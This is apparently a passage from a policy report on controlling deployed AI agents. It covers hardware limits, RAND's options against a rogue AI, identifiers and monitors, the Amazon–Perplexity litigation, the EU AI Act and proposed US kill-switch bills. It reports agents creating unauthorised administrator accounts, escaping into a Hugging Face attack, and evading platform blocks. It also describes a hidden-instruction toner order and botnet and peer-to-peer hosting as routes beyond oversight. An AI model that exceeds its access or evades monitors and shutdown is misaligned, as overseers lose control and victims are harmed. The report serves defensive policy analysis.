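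*Resourced Authority* is a theoretical paper with proofs about how participants would behave, and its scheme suits few of the agents this report covers. Chandra and colleagues have in mind agents like one that allocates a city's electricity, which affects a known community and whose mistakes people can reverse. They exclude personal assistants, which have one principal and no community to vote on them, and agents that could cause irreversible harm. A compute budget wouldn't restrain the latter well, because a harmful action such as a ruinous bank transfer may use fewer tokens than a harmless one such as writing a shopping list. The main unsolved problem in the scheme is that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

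### How control over hardware weakens

All these measures become less effective as models of equal ability get smaller. If the memory needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 1,000 gigabytes today would take 125 in three years, which fits on a single 141-gigabyte chip, and about 8 in seven years, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The actual rate is uncertain. The estimates Barnett cites are for training, where the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Over two years, that would reduce a run of 100,000 chips to about 11,000 at the slow end and 28 at the fast end. The range is too wide to help a regulator much in planning, but even the slow end would weaken a fixed limit on training within a few years.

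The strongest models have continued to need large machines, so control over hardware would still affect the most capable agents even as it became less effective against older ones. It would also keep limiting how many agents one operator could run. This is enough if the main worry is the most capable agents, but not if a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into hospital networks, is dangerous regardless of what frontier models can do.

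Operators could also spread inference over machines that belong to many people. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer networks in which computers join without central approval and divide the work among themselves. If one machine drops out, others take over, so regulators have no single host to give orders to and no obvious place to intervene. They note that no training network had become fully decentralised by 2025, though companies were working towards it for both training and inference. Volunteers gave Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, the use of 280,000 GPUs at its peak, but its work divides into independent pieces much more easily than a language model's does.

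A model that is split among homes has to send intermediate results across the internet for every token. If ten homes each hold a tenth of the model and every hop takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least half a second, so one agent gets two tokens per second instead of the 20 assumed above. Hijacked household devices would do much worse. At the 0.39 tokens per second that 15 television boxes managed in Anthropic's test, a botnet of two million boxes, the size of Kimwolf, would produce

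2,000,000 / 15 × 0.39 = 52,000 tokens per second,

if boxes in different homes cooperated as well as those in the test. Under the earlier assumptions, 26 servers could do as much, and with a far larger model. Spreading inference over other people's machines is therefore a poor way to run a big fleet, and owners can remove their own machines at any time. But a patient agent may not need speed, and 52,000 tokens per second could support a great many slow agents that hosts can't reach.

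Smuggling also weakens control, because smuggled chips may leave no records for officials to follow. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to a June 2026 report by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. If all of that was servers, at an assumed $400,000 each, it would be 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips, enough for a large training run. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, has also faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

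Location checks and expiring licences are natural responses to chip smuggling, and both would work best if manufacturers built them into new chips. But they are more useful for controlling training than for controlling agents. Most people who want to run a harmful agent can legally rent or buy a server, so even an excellent anti-smuggling system would not detect them.

The hardest problem is a country that refuses to cooperate. Its cloud hosts could serve anyone, and agents running there could act on computers in other countries through the internet. Barnett also thinks governments might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. He thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few uncooperative countries, as long as they don't have too much hardware in total.

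Control of supply somewhat strengthens that argument. A country without its own advanced chip factories depends on others for replacement chips, and a proposed American law, the Match Act, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. But withholding supplies takes years to have an effect, while an agent can do damage within hours. Withholding them also gives the excluded country a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would leave foreign governments with even less influence over its hosts.

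### Extreme measures

If AI agents spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider attacking the infrastructure the agents run on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Near its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square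 kilometres of land would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack and retaliate. The pulses might also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever survived, so Vermeer doubts this option is viable.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would be hard. One way is to make the largest networks stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the United States would have to control many foreign companies at once. Another way is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies expired, but an AI could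 still use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agents. In the growth model described earlier, it would lower the rate at which they copy themselves but could also lower the rate at which people remove them, because defenders coordinate over the internet too. Banks, emergency services and factories would also lose connections they depend on.

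Vermeer considers specialised AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue agents needed. Others would find the agents and delete them. Defenders could run these hunters on whole data centres, while the agents might be limited to machines they could break into. But a hunter independent enough to defeat the agents might itself escape control, and restrictions that keep it safe might also make it too weak.

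The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre or dividing a network into separate sections. Vermeer expects these would usually be better when authorities can identify specific targets, because they cause less damage and carry less risk of nuclear retaliation. He wants governments to plan and coordinate such responses before a crisis, since there may be no time to negotiate during one.

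## Platforms, credentials and payments as a control point

An agent does most of its work through services that belong to other people. The owners of those services can block the agent regardless of which model it runs. This matters most in arrangement D, where everything else is on the operator's own machine.

To refuse an agent, though, a company first has to recognise it, which is often the harder task.

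### Registries of add-ons

Many operators extend their agents with add-ons written by strangers. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, combine written instructions with code, and operators can get them from a public registry called ClawHub. An office that wants its assistant to compare toner prices can install a skill for that in a minute. The skill then has the same access as the assistant, including to the office's mailbox and payment card.

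Criminals noticed this quickly. Besides the 14 fake add-ons mentioned earlier, Koi Security reported in February 2026 that 341 (about 12%) of the 2,857 skills it had checked on ClawHub were malicious. Most were designed to get operators to install password-stealing software. OpenClaw's developers responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check the skills.

Removing a harmful skill from a registry protects everyone who hasn't installed it yet, whichever model they use. Copies that operators have already installed keep working unless the harness checks for withdrawn skills. Scanning can miss harmful skills because the harmful part may be an ordinary English sentence. For example, "Forward all invoices to this address" is a reasonable instruction if the address belongs to the office's accountant. Operators can also install skills from other places, so a registry has little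 power over someone who wants a harmful agent.

### Logins, and companies that halt their own agents

The simplest way to give an agent access to an account is to hand over the password. The agent can then do everything its operator can, and the service sees only a correct login. A safer way is to use a token, a separate key that the service issues to one program, usually for certain actions and a limited time. If an email provider cancels an agent's token, the agent loses access to the mailbox but its operator does not.

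Meta uses a different safeguard for Muse, a personal agent it launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's assurance that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. This should make it harder for a hidden instruction in an email to trick the model into revealing a password, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing an account once it has logged in. Meta relies on other checks for that. Muse asks its user to confirm sensitive actions, and a monitoring agent called Sentinel has to approve whatever Muse sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

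Employers can use credentials to stop agents on their own networks. If an employer gives an agent its own account in the company's login system, an administrator can disable that account and cut off the agent's access to mail, files and purchasing at once, even without knowing which laptop it runs on. If the agent uses an employee's login, disabling it also locks out the employee. Products such as the MuleSoft kill switch automate the shutoff, but somebody has to know that the agent exists. The agent may also have acquired other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did when they created 22 administrator accounts.

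### Three ways to make agents visible

Chan and colleagues (2024) use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three measures that could provide it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows an agent produced it. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line of data in a request to a website. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" with details such as safety test results, past incidents, the tools the agent may use and the people responsible for it. If several people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could look up its card and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

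Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behaviour while it acts. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, because it has to flag violations immediately. It can also reveal problems that involve many agents, such as competing shops' agents raising prices together. A monitor can pause an agent temporarily. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest holding an unusually large transaction until the user approves it, as banks do when they suspect fraud.

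Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so that people can investigate later. They are most useful for harm that takes time to appear. A hiring agent might treat one group of applicants unfairly for a year before anyone compared enough decisions to notice. Logs may therefore have to outlast the agent. If a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory, an investigator would need both agents' logs.

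A company can monitor an agent without keeping logs. Some cloud providers already offered this to business customers in 2024, screening their requests for abuse without storing them. A law firm might accept this more readily than having its documents stored for a month, but an investigator would later have no stored requests to examine.

### What happens when no company runs the agent

All three measures work best when one company runs the agent for its customers, because that company sees all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues expected such companies to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. This reason is weaker now than in 2024 because the best open-weight models are only months behind. The measures would weaken roughly as follows in the four arrangements.

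| Arrangement | Who can attach an identifier | Who can monitor in real time | Who can keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lab's own servers | The lab | The lab, across the whole task | The lab |
| B: customer's harness, hosted model | The operator, through the harness | The model provider, for prompts and replies | The provider for model calls, the operator for actions |
| C: open weights, rented host | The operator | The host for computing load, services for their own part | The operator; services for their own part |
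| D: open weights, operator's machine | The operator | Services, for their own part | The operator; services for their own part |

In C and D, nearly everything except the services' own records depends on the operator. A host could require a customer with a very large deployment to show that its agents carry identifiers, but it would probably not require this of a customer with only one server. An operator can also build an agent from several companies' systems, none of them important enough on its own to justify that requirement.

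Chan and colleagues suggest making access to services conditional on identification. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent that lacked an identifier from a company the bank trusted. The agent's operator would then have to identify it or go without the bank's services. This gives the bank some influence even over agents that no lab can stop, as long as the bank can tell that it is dealing with an agent.

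### Signed visits and emerging standards

Work on identifiers has continued since 2024. The follow-up paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* covers identity binding and ways to undo an agent's actions. In early 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on standards for agents, including how they should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so a criminal could ignore them, but shops and banks could refuse to deal with agents that don't meet them.

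Network companies already have a working way to verify which company runs an agent. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began supporting a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against the published key. The website's owner can then admit one company's agents and block another's.

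Signatures would let sites detect impostors like the scanners GreyNoise documented, which can copy a crawler's label but can't produce its signature without the secret key. But a signature shows only which company's agent is visiting, not who sent it or whether the task is honest. An OpenClaw user could create their own keys at home, though a shop would have no particular reason to trust them. Sites also can't identify an agent by a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign their visits this way either.

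### One identified agent buys toner

Payment firms can check an agent just before it spends someone's money. In October 2025, Visa announced a scheme that uses similar signatures to let shops recognise approved agents at checkout. Muse pays with a single-use card number from the payment service Link by Stripe, so a thief who steals the number after the purchase can't spend anything with it.

Suppose the office's assistant has all of these protections. It signs its visits, it has a token for the shop, and it receives a card number that works once, at that shop, for up to $200. An order would then pass through these checks:

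| Step | Who checks | What they check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the shop's website | Network company | Whether the signature matches a published key | A recognised agent may have bad instructions |
| Logging in | Shop | Whether the token is valid and allows purchases | Someone may have hijacked the assistant |
| Choosing the goods | Monitor at the lab or in the harness | Whether the order breaks a rule | A harmful order may look normal |
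| Confirming | A person at the office | Goods, price and delivery address | The person may not read them |
| Paying | Card issuer | The card number, the shop and the amount | The issuer can't see where the goods go |

If an email with hidden instructions told the agent to send forty toner cartridges to a stranger, the order would cost $2,400 at $60 each, and the card issuer would decline the payment. But an attacker could ask for three, which would cost only $180. Because the agent does belong to the office and has permission to buy toner, that order would pass every automatic check unless someone had written a rule about delivery addresses.

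If the shop and the model provider both record the identifier, an investigator can still trace the order afterwards to the prompt that caused it, even if the office has kept no logs.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns whether a platform may exclude an agent that its own customer has sent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Comet runs on the customer's computer. When the customer asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the customer's browser.

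Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that Amazon requires shopping agents to identify themselves and accused Perplexity of designing its Comet browser to look like Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, so anyone who may shop on Amazon may have Comet's assistant do it for them.

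In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She relied on an earlier case in which a company kept collecting data from Facebook accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal.

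On 4 August the appeals court overturned the injunction. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer using it is the one accessing Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges.

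The decision is narrow. The court said it was not creating a legal regime for agents and did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. In a comment published with McCarthy's analysis, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out that a software company might still become liable if it did more to help its users' agents, though nobody knows how much more help that would take.

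Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports the court's objection that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Perplexity asked for the complaint to be dismissed. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing in November the trial judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. That would fit the appeals court's reasoning, since an employee is clearly a person.

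*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has made a final decision on whether Amazon may exclude the assistant, and no injunction currently keeps it out.

None of these rulings obliges Amazon to let agents in. On the evening of 20 September, 12 days after Muse's launch, Amazon blocked it after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon did not need a court order to do this. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' credentials and collected account data. Shoppers saw a pop-up with the message that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had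 agreed to.

Platforms currently have a harder time getting a court order against an agent's maker under anti-hacking law, at least when the agent works through the user's own browser. They can still use technical blocks and their contracts with customers. Technical blocks are more useful than contracts to a regulator who wants to stop a harmful agent quickly.

### An agent that passes as its user

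A technical block works only if the platform can detect the agent. For example, an OpenClaw assistant on somebody's home computer might open a browser, log in to the owner's account and buy toner. The shop would see the right password, a familiar network address, a common browser and a valid card in the account holder's name.

Amazon's experience with Comet suggests that agents are hard to block. *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026) reports Amazon's claim, made as a party to a lawsuit, that it introduced a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Muse may have been easier to block because it runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta provides, instead of on the customer's laptop. Traffic from such machines probably has recognisable features, while Comet's traffic comes from each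 user's home.

A shop could look for other signs, such as clicks that come too regularly. But even a good detector would make many mistakes if disguised agents were rare. Suppose they make 1% of a million visits, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human visitors. It would flag

0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 agents and 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900 people.

More than half of the visitors it stopped would be human customers. A shop might tolerate this if it only asked them to solve a short puzzle, but probably not if it closed their accounts.

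Chan and colleagues discuss puzzles meant to be solvable only by humans and identity checks for risky actions, and warn that agents may learn to solve the puzzles or use forged documents. In this case the agent wouldn't need to do either, because its owner is a real person who can solve the puzzle, show a passport and then hand the session back to the agent. The checks don't establish who controls the session afterwards.

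The platform's remaining option is to act against the customer's account, which the customer allowed by accepting its terms. This will deter many people who would lose years of order history or a business mailbox, but the platform would also lose sales. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, and over a quarter of its active users shopped with it, according to Mark Zuckerberg's figures, cited in Tyagi's *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*. A shop would be reluctant to close the accounts of people who spend more than $200 at a time.

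To stop most harmful agents, a platform does not need to know whether a human or software is acting. A bank can stop a transfer to a known fraudster in either case. Limits on what an account may do, how fast it may act and how much money it may move work even against a perfectly disguised agent, though they can't be used to tell that it is software.

### Privacy, platform power and evasion

Agent identifiers could reduce people's privacy. If people use agents for much of their business, records of the agents' activity would reveal much about their owners' lives. For example, if someone's agent booked a clinic appointment and wrote to a lawyer, an identifier that appeared in both places would link the two. Chan and colleagues reply that access to the records can vary with the need for it. Researchers could receive only totals, and an investigator could get a name after showing an independent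 adjudicator a compelling reason. These limits would help against routine surveillance, but less against a data breach or a government that ignores the adjudicator.

Platforms could also use control over agents to protect their business. Amazon's advertising brings in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent can skip the advertisements. UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store* relays a Fortune report that Amazon and Meta have been negotiating over Muse but had not reached an agreement, with advertising and search results among the main issues. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent before they list it. Yet Amazon's own agent buys from other companies' sites without asking brands first, though they can opt out.

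Amazon's worries about passwords may be sincere, but a government that relied on platforms to control agents would be relying on companies with other reasons to admit or refuse them. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. Goldman sees a dilemma, because website owners need to keep out hostile visitors but will also claim more power than that requires.

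Requiring identifiers from approved companies only carries a similar danger. Users might have to choose an agent from one of a few large firms, even if those agents recorded too much about them or worked badly in their language. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues propose open-source identifiers and point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that gives websites free security certificates. A free certificate for agents would let in a hobbyist's agent, but also a fraudster's unless somebody had checked who was behind it. Chan and colleagues would also limit the requirement to risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and suggest that courts could treat users more leniently if their agents carried identifiers.

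A further objection is that platforms will turn away honest agents, which identify themselves, while failing to detect dishonest ones. Amazon's conduct gives some support to this objection. If a platform bans shopping agents, one that identifies itself is easier to block, so its maker has a reason to disguise it.

Services can encourage agents to identify themselves by offering those that do an API, a direct interface for software that is faster and less error-prone than clicking through pages meant for people. Chan and colleagues expect many operators to choose it for convenience. Some shops seem willing to cooperate, since Meta formed partnerships with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy early in Muse's development. This could lead most ordinary agents to identify themselves, and platforms could then concentrate on the remaining visitors. Criminals would still stay hidden, but they would have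 to give up the API.

### Harm that no cooperating platform sees

Some agents cause harm without asking any service for permission. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network through a software flaw bypasses the normal login, and no shop or card issuer is involved. The owners of the machines can't refuse access to an agent they haven't noticed. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested exploited flaws of this kind.

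An agent can also contribute to harm without contacting anyone. In arrangement D, it can write malicious code, design a fraud or plan an attack entirely on its operator's computer. If a person then carries out the plan, the services involved deal with a human customer and have no agent to identify.

Some payments don't pass through any company that can refuse them. A ransomware gang can demand cryptocurrency, which the victim sends directly to an address that no card issuer controls. An exchange may block the gang from converting the proceeds into ordinary money, but by then the victim has paid. The same gang can rent servers and buy stolen passwords from sellers who have no interest in checking their customers. Email is somewhat easier to control because the companies that receive it can filter it, but an operator with a private mail server can keep sending from new addresses.

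## What the law requires of developers, operators and platforms

Model providers, hosts and platforms mostly decide for themselves whether to stop an agent. A law can make that decision for them, but most AI statutes in Europe and the United States bind the developers of large models. After release, these developers' main duties are to keep documents up to date and report incidents. Only the European Union's law appears to give a regulator explicit power to have a released model withdrawn.

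### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built with them. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its offices are, must keep its technical documentation up to date and give firms that build on the model the information they need. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from most of these documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious risks and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. All these duties continue while the model is on the market.

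The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now the Commission has less power over some of the older models that agents use.

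Withdrawing a hosted model could stop agents across the EU as quickly as the suspension of Fable 5 did. If the model is open-weight, a withdrawal would affect only the official files and the developer's own servers, because Article 93 gives the Commission no power over anyone who has already downloaded the weights.

Other parts of the Act apply to operators. A person or organisation that uses an AI system for work, rather than privately, is called a "deployer". Deployers have few duties unless the use is high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure. They must then monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee it. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the authorities. If a system breaks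 the rules, a national authority can order the parties responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it.

These rules could cover an agent in arrangement D, because they bind whoever uses the system, but they don't apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act as adopted also exempts most high-risk systems that are in use before the rules start, unless someone significantly changes their design. If that cut-off moves with the new dates, an agent that a company sets up next summer could remain exempt for years.

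### Three state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new model, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. After release, all companies covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give any official the power to order a model shut down.

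SB 53 might not have required a report on the attack on Hugging Face. The law counts losing control of a model as an incident only if this causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California model but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that Rep. Trahan's office wrote for a federal bill discussed below groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as closely related frontier-safety laws, and describes all three as covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On that description, the three laws would give officials more information about what developers are doing but no way to stop an agent that someone is running.

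### One small firm's agent

Take a recruitment firm in Dublin with four employees. It has downloaded GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and runs it with OpenClaw on a computer in the office. The agent answers routine mail and orders supplies. In December 2026 the AI Act would divide the duties roughly like this:

| Who | Duties under the AI Act | Whether a regulator could use them to stop the agent |
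|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Those of a model developer, with the heavier set if training used more than 10^25 operations | No, because Z.ai can't reach the copy |
| OpenClaw's developers | Few, since they give the software away | No |
| The firm | Perhaps to make sure people know they are dealing with software | Hardly, for ordinary mail and supplies |
| Mail company, shop and card issuer | None to recognise or refuse the agent | No |

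If the firm then lets the agent rank job applicants, the Act would treat it as the system's provider as well as its deployer, because it has turned a general tool to a high-risk use. The firm would need a risk-management process and technical documentation, which is a lot of work for four people. Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the firm might avoid them if its system was running before then and it made no significant changes.

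The EU's data protection regulation, an older law, fills part of this gap because the agent handles personal data in the firm's mail. Ireland's data protection authority can ban that processing, and the ban would bind the firm regardless of who made the model. But the authority would first have to hear of the problem, and a ban would not cover an agent that causes harm without handling personal data.

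If the same firm were in Sacramento, New York or Chicago, the state frontier laws would impose no duties on it. It would still have to obey ordinary laws on contracts, fraud and discrimination, and a victim could sue it, though usually only after the damage was done. Z.ai would have duties in California only if it had trained GLM-5.2 with more than 10^26 operations.

### Two proposed shutdown powers

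The US government has already forced the suspension of a deployed model without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, likewise objected that there was no published threshold, technical finding or independent review.

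Two U.S. House bills from July 2026 would create a legal procedure for government intervention. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and would let the government order them to use it. The *FRONTIER Act*, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine emergency orders with reporting and audit duties for developers.

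| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| What the official must find | That a "covered incident" has occurred | That a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
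| Who must obey | A company that offers a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, its affiliates, and others who knowingly act with them |
| How long the order lasts | No fixed limit | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, and renewable |
| How the company can object | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days | At a hearing with a decision within 30 days; in court only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds |
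| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if wilful |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would need to be able to stop inference, end all access to a model, or suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. An order could stop one customer's agent or every agent that calls the model. This would work for arrangement A, and for arrangement B until the operator finds a substitute. The company would have to warn affected operators and users as far as practicable, and officials would check that it had obeyed the order. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether dependent services could move to a backup or an earlier version.

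The bill does little to regulate open-weight models. It applies to companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only publishes weights. It could cover a host that earned $500 million from selling access to the same model, but few hosts are likely to earn that much from one open-weight model. The Secretary could widen the definitions each year and would have to consider how developers release their weights.

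Many open-weight models would also fall below the bill's other threshold, which covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Assume that an A100 costs $2 an hour and does about 4.5 × 10^17 useful operations in that time. Training gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 operations, would then have cost

5 × 10^24 / (4.5 × 10^17) × $2 ≈ $22 million.

The bill is unclear on whether failed experiments count towards the total, but they would have to cost more than three times as much as the final run for the bill to cover this model.

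A covered incident is one in which a system sabotages a shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. The definition also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. If an email tricks an office's AI assistant into ordering toner for a stranger, the assistant is pursuing a goal that its operator didn't intend. Read literally, the definition would cover this, and the model provider would have to report it once it knew. The government's response would have to be proportionate, so it presumably wouldn't shut down the model over such a minor incident, but the category is too broad for a company to use it to identify which events matter.

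The definition also leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this may exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test that used a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu could answer that a test is no longer structured once its agents are loose on the internet, but the bill doesn't say so. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so even if the bill covered the attack, a report would not have been due until 4 August, six days after the company had switched off the last version it found.

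#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act expressly covers a developer's internal use of its models, and officials could act before any harm occurred. But its threshold is far higher. A single incident must pose a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that no human meaningfully supervises or a model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack was of a listed kind, but officials might have struggled to show that it threatened harm on this scale.

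Commerce could restrict a model for everyone or only for particular people, purposes or access channels. It could therefore make a lab cut off certain customers' agents while leaving the rest running. A cloud company that resold the model under contract would probably also have to comply once it knew about the order.

Under the bill, an order could cover an open-weight model without binding everyone who runs it. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so an order could stop a developer from releasing them or distributing them further. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned or compressed ones. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights last year and runs them at home isn't acting together with the developer in any ordinary sense, so the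 stranger might remain free to run a fine-tuned copy even if the order covered it. A host that had downloaded the files itself would be a harder case, which a court would probably have to settle.

The compute threshold narrows the bill's reach further. At 10^26 operations, it is 20 times the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120B and 25 times that of DeepSeek-R1. The new Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

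The bill would also prevent a repeat of the June order on the same grounds, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. An official could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and try to use export controls again. The new procedure could also be slow to correct a mistake, since a provisional order could last 45 days before a court could consider anything but a constitutional challenge. By comparison, the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days.

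### The dispute over a mandatory switch

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September 2026 that an off switch may need to be mandatory for frontier developers, The Indian Express (2026) reported. He said most labs already have ways of shutting their systems down. He wants lawmakers to consider making this voluntary practice a requirement, with public debate about the technical details and how to verify and enforce it. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu similarly argues that no law currently guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down.

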